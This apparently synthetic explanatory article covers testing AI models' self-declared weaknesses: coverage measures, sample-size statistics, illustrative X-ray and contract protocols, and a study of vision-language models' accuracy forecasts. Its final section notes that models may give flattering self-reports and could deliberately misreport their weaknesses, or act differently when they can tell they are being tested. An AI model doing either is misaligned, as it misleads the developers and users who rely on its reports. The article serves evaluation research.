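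Some newer database tools guarantee that they will find, say, 95% of the matching records. A cheap model screens every record and passes only the uncertain ones to a stronger model. *ACTIS* (Marchant, Borovica-Gajic and colleagues, 2026) audited several of these tools on 42 benchmarks. One tool, LOTUS, missed its guarantee on 90.5% of them, and in the worst case it fell more than 76 percentage points short. The researchers' own program met its guarantee on all 42. Under these guarantees, though, a record counts as matching if the stronger model accepts it, and that model can be wrong, so a person should still check a random sample of both the selected and the rejected records.

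Writing the rule may take several attempts. A researcher who tried SemSlicer asked for texts about gender, received many that only contained words like "she", and realised that they wanted texts about power imbalances. In a verification, any revisions to the rule have to be made before anyone knows how the model scored.

### Three measures

A tester can score the model's list of weak subtypes in three ways. The first is the share of listed subtypes that turn out to be weak. The second is the share of all the model's errors that fall in those confirmed subtypes. The third is how much better the list performs than forecasts from another model or an informed person.

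Take the earlier system, which makes 39 errors in 1,000 random cases, and suppose it declares three weak subtypes.

| Group | Cases | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared subtype A | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Declared subtype B | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| Declared subtype C | 50 | 1 | 2% |
| Everything else | 800 | 16 | 2% |

Only A is weak, so one of the three declarations is correct. A contains 20 of the 39 errors, so the list covers 51% of them. Errors in B and C don't count toward coverage, so a model can't raise the figure by declaring subtypes that aren't weak.

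A tester can collect extra cases of a rare subtype to confirm that the system is weak on it. But the tester has to measure coverage on random cases, because the extra ones would inflate that subtype's share of the errors. Coverage estimates are also uncertain when there are few errors. With 39 errors, the true figure could be anywhere from about 36% to 66%.

*EvalTree* uses similar measures to compare lists of weaknesses that programs generate from graded results. Nobody knows all of a real model's weaknesses, so *EvalTree* had to simulate an imaginary model's results to measure how complete a list was. Counting errors avoids the need to know every weakness, but the count includes scattered errors that belong to no subtype. If the 19 errors outside A are scattered, no list of weak subtypes could cover more than 51% of the errors.

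To compare the self-report with outside forecasts, suppose a specialist who knows the task but hasn't seen the results also names three subtypes, including A, and another model names three that aren't weak. The self-report covers 51 percentage points more of the errors than the other model's list, but no more than the specialist's. The warning is true and useful, but the developer could have got it from the specialist.

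The comparison is fair only if all the forecasters have the same information and can name the same number of subtypes. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) applies this principle by comparing models' reports about their own settings with guesses by other models that see the same prompt and output. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes a stricter standard, under which a self-report has to be more reliable than any outside method that needs no more computation than the self-report does.

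*Knowing Without Naming* (2026) found that an outside forecast, the average failure rate of five other models on a question, predicted a model's failure better than any probe of its own internal activity. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) provides some contrary evidence. It found that models' explanations of their own answers helped to predict their behaviour more than explanations written by models from other families, but these explanations concerned single answers rather than kinds of question.

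### How many cases a test needs

To confirm a weakness, the tester compares accuracy on the declared subtype with accuracy on other cases. A standard formula, which appears in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, gives the number of cases needed in each group:

$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

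$p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two accuracies. The $z$ values are 1.96 for a 5% risk of a false alarm and 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the test's power). For accuracies of 60% and 95%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.2875 / 0.1225 = 18.4, which rounds up to 19 cases in each group.

This calculation relies on a bell-curve approximation, which is rough for so few cases. A correction described in *Hypothesis testing and sample size considerations for the test-negative design* raises the number to 24. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, warn about the same approximation in tests of language models. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets every question right, the usual interval has zero width, as if the model's accuracy were certain to be 100%.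 They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which is more reliable in small samples.

Smaller gaps take many more cases to detect. Distinguishing 80% accuracy from 95% takes 73 cases in each group, and distinguishing 90% from 95% takes 432. Checking the predicted error rate also takes more cases than confirming that a weakness exists. If a model gets 11 of 19 cases right, the Wilson interval for its accuracy runs from 36% to 77%. Narrowing that to about 10 percentage points either way takes roughly 92 cases.

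Supporting a claim of high reliability takes a much larger test. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of 300 cases without a failure would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. So after 300 cases without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. More generally, after $n$ cases without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about $3/n$, which is known as the *rule of three*. Drug researchers use it to estimate how common a side effect could be if it never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also applies to subgroups, such as patients of a certain age.

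If a subtype makes up 2% of the cases people bring to a system, a tester has to draw about 15,000 random cases to find 300 of that subtype. Only those 300 need verified answers, but a person or program has to screen all 15,000. Confirming an admitted weakness takes only 19 cases of the subtype, which means screening about 950. A good system may also fail the 300-case test by bad luck. If its true error rate is 0.5%, it has a 22% chance of passing all 300 cases.

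Some of this difference comes from how strict the 1% claim is. Six cases without a failure can rule out a 40% error rate on one named subtype, because a system with that error rate would pass all six just under 5% of the time ($0.6^6$). "I have no other weak subtypes" is harder to verify mainly because it covers every subtype, including those nobody has thought of testing.

A random sample puts some limit on what the list could have left out. In the example, 19 errors fell outside subtype A. An undeclared subtype with a 40% error rate would produce that many errors in about 47 of the 1,000 cases, so such a subtype probably doesn't make up much more than 5% of cases. But a subtype that makes up one case in 1,000 would appear about once in the sample, and the model could fail on it every time without anyone noticing.

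Testers can easily confirm the weaknesses a model admits, but ruling out undeclared ones takes a lot of testing and is practically impossible for very rare subtypes. A published list should state which subtypes the tester found weak, which passed, and how many cases each test used. Users shouldn't assume the model is reliable on everything else.

### Two illustrative protocols

The table sketches a full test for a chest X-ray model that can reply in text and another for a language model that answers questions about contracts. Both tests are illustrations with invented numbers.

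| Step | Chest X-ray model | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Misses 40% of collapsed lungs when no chest drain is visible, and 5% otherwise | Gets 30% of answers wrong when a deadline depends on another clause, and 5% otherwise |
| Deciding which cases belong | Radiologists look for a drain without seeing the model's answer | Another company's model applies the rule to every question, and a person checks a sample |
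| Cases | Consecutive films from one hospital, until there are 19 collapsed lungs with a drain and 19 without | 2,000 random questions from ordinary use, about 100 of which belong |
| Right answers | A CT scan taken within hours, or several radiologists reading separately | Two contract lawyers working separately |
| Outside forecasts | A radiologist and another X-ray model | A lawyer and another language model |
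| When to repeat | After a new version, threshold or type of scanner | After a new version, set of instructions or reasoning setting |

Before either test, the model and the outside forecasters write down their lists, and the tester decides how large a gap counts as a weakness, such as 20 percentage points.

Suppose the X-ray model detects 18 of the 19 collapsed lungs that have a drain and 11 of the 19 that don't. If drains made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise about 2% of the time, so the result supports the declaration. Doctors would have good reason not to rely on the model to rule out a collapsed lung when there is no drain, although the test can't show that the miss rate is exactly 40%.

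If 2% of the films without drains show a collapsed lung, the earlier figures apply, so it would take about 950 of these films to confirm the weakness, or about 15,000 to support a claim that the model misses fewer than 1% of the collapsed lungs. It is also difficult to establish which films really show a collapsed lung. Testing only patients who had a CT scan would leave out many whom doctors thought were healthy, and several radiologists reading the same film might all miss a very small collapse.

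The contract test can also measure coverage, because its questions are a random sample. It would still reveal little about a clause that appears once in every 5,000 contracts.

### The closest trial so far

No published study seems to have run a complete test of this kind. The closest is *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (Kim and Moon, 2026), which had 27 open and six commercial models predict their accuracy on different kinds of questions about pictures, such as counting objects, reading text and judging depth. Each model received a definition and two examples of each kind, then estimated how many of 100 such questions it would get right. The study compared these estimates with the models' results on 12,855 questions.

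The open models that followed the answer format predicted 84% accuracy on average and achieved 72%. Some of the strongest models underestimated their accuracy, Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 18 percentage points. Kim and Moon also compared kinds of question in pairs. The open models' forecasts identified which kind was harder for that model only 52% of the time, while the average accuracy of other models identified it 94% of the time. A good overall forecast could also hide large mistakes about particular kinds of question. GPT-6.1 Terra predicted 86% overall and achieved 87%, but it expected to do worst at searching high-resolution pictures for details, where its 94% accuracy was among its best results.

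Part of the study concerned subtypes within a single task, counting the objects in a picture. As the number of objects rose, every open model's accuracy fell by more than the model had predicted. Of the 27 open models, 22 predicted nearly the same accuracy for pictures with 21 to 50 objects as for pictures with one to three, so they would not have warned users about crowded pictures.

Kim and Moon also tested whether the forecasts contained anything specific to each model. They used other models' average accuracy to predict each model's accuracy on each kind of question, and recorded how far the actual accuracy was above or below the prediction. They did the same with the model's forecasts, then correlated the two sets of differences. The correlation for the open models averaged 0.12, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.28, so their forecasts may have contained no information about each model's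 particular weaknesses.

The probabilities that models assigned to their own answers were a better signal than their stated forecasts. Each model answered five questions of each subtype without learning whether it was right, and the researchers averaged these probabilities. On the same test, the correlation rose to 0.26 and was positive for 23 of the 26 open models. For GPT-6 Luna it was 0.46, compared with −0.03 for its stated forecasts. A developer could therefore let a model try a few questions of each subtype and use the probabilities to decide which subtypes to test first.

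Training helped less. After being trained on their past accuracy, three models could forecast their overall accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of question to within about two percentage points. But when asked which of two unfamiliar kinds they would do better on, they were right only 48% to 68% of the time. Training them on another model's results worked about as well as training them on their own.

Kim and Moon chose the kinds of question themselves, so no model had to name a weakness unprompted. Their study compares self-reports with outside forecasts, but it doesn't show how many weaknesses a model would name correctly or what share of its errors those weaknesses would cover.

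### How self-reports can mislead

A vague declaration can cover many errors without being useful. Suppose the system with 39 errors declares itself weak on "unusual or difficult cases", and 600 of the 1,000 cases fit that description. The 600 include all 50 cases of subtype A, with 20 errors, and 550 others, with 11. The declaration covers 79% of the errors, but the error rate in the cases it covers is only 5%, barely above the overall 3.9%. Requiring a large gap in accuracy would rule out such a declaration.

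Some vague claims don't need testing because any chatbot could make them, such as the claim that its knowledge has a cutoff date. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) sorted self-reports that had failed to identify a model's target behaviour, separating claims of this kind from descriptions of some other distinctive behaviour.

A model could also declare so many weaknesses that some prove right by luck, and automatic searches for weaknesses share this problem. *EvalTree* limited the length of each list of weaknesses because a program could otherwise raise its score by adding many overly specific descriptions. Limiting how many weaknesses a model can declare would also help prevent alert fatigue.

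Models may copy their declarations from public reports about AI. A copied warning can be correct, but it may describe older or weaker models. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learn a general picture of AI assistants from text about them. When models saw the exact test questions, their answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their own behaviour about as well as their answers about themselves, with correlations of 0.28 and 0.24. A tester can ask a model about itself and about AI agents in general, then check whether the answers differ. A difference may also reflect a flattering bias, as models predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

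For many tasks, the right answers are unknown or arrive months later. Testing only the cases that are easy to check could leave out the ones a model finds hardest. Using another model as a judge doesn't solve this if the judge makes the same mistakes, and the same limit applies to judges that check confessions. The tester may have to pay experts to determine the right answers for a small random sample, or report that the declaration is untested.

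A model could also misreport its weaknesses deliberately, so the evidence should come from tests that it can't distinguish from ordinary use.

Updates and changes of setting can move the boundary, so each declaration should name the version and settings it covers and expire when either changes. Retesting an admitted weakness takes a few dozen cases, so a developer could do it with every release. Renewing a claim that the error rate on a rare subtype is below 1% would take far more work, especially if nobody has kept the earlier cases.
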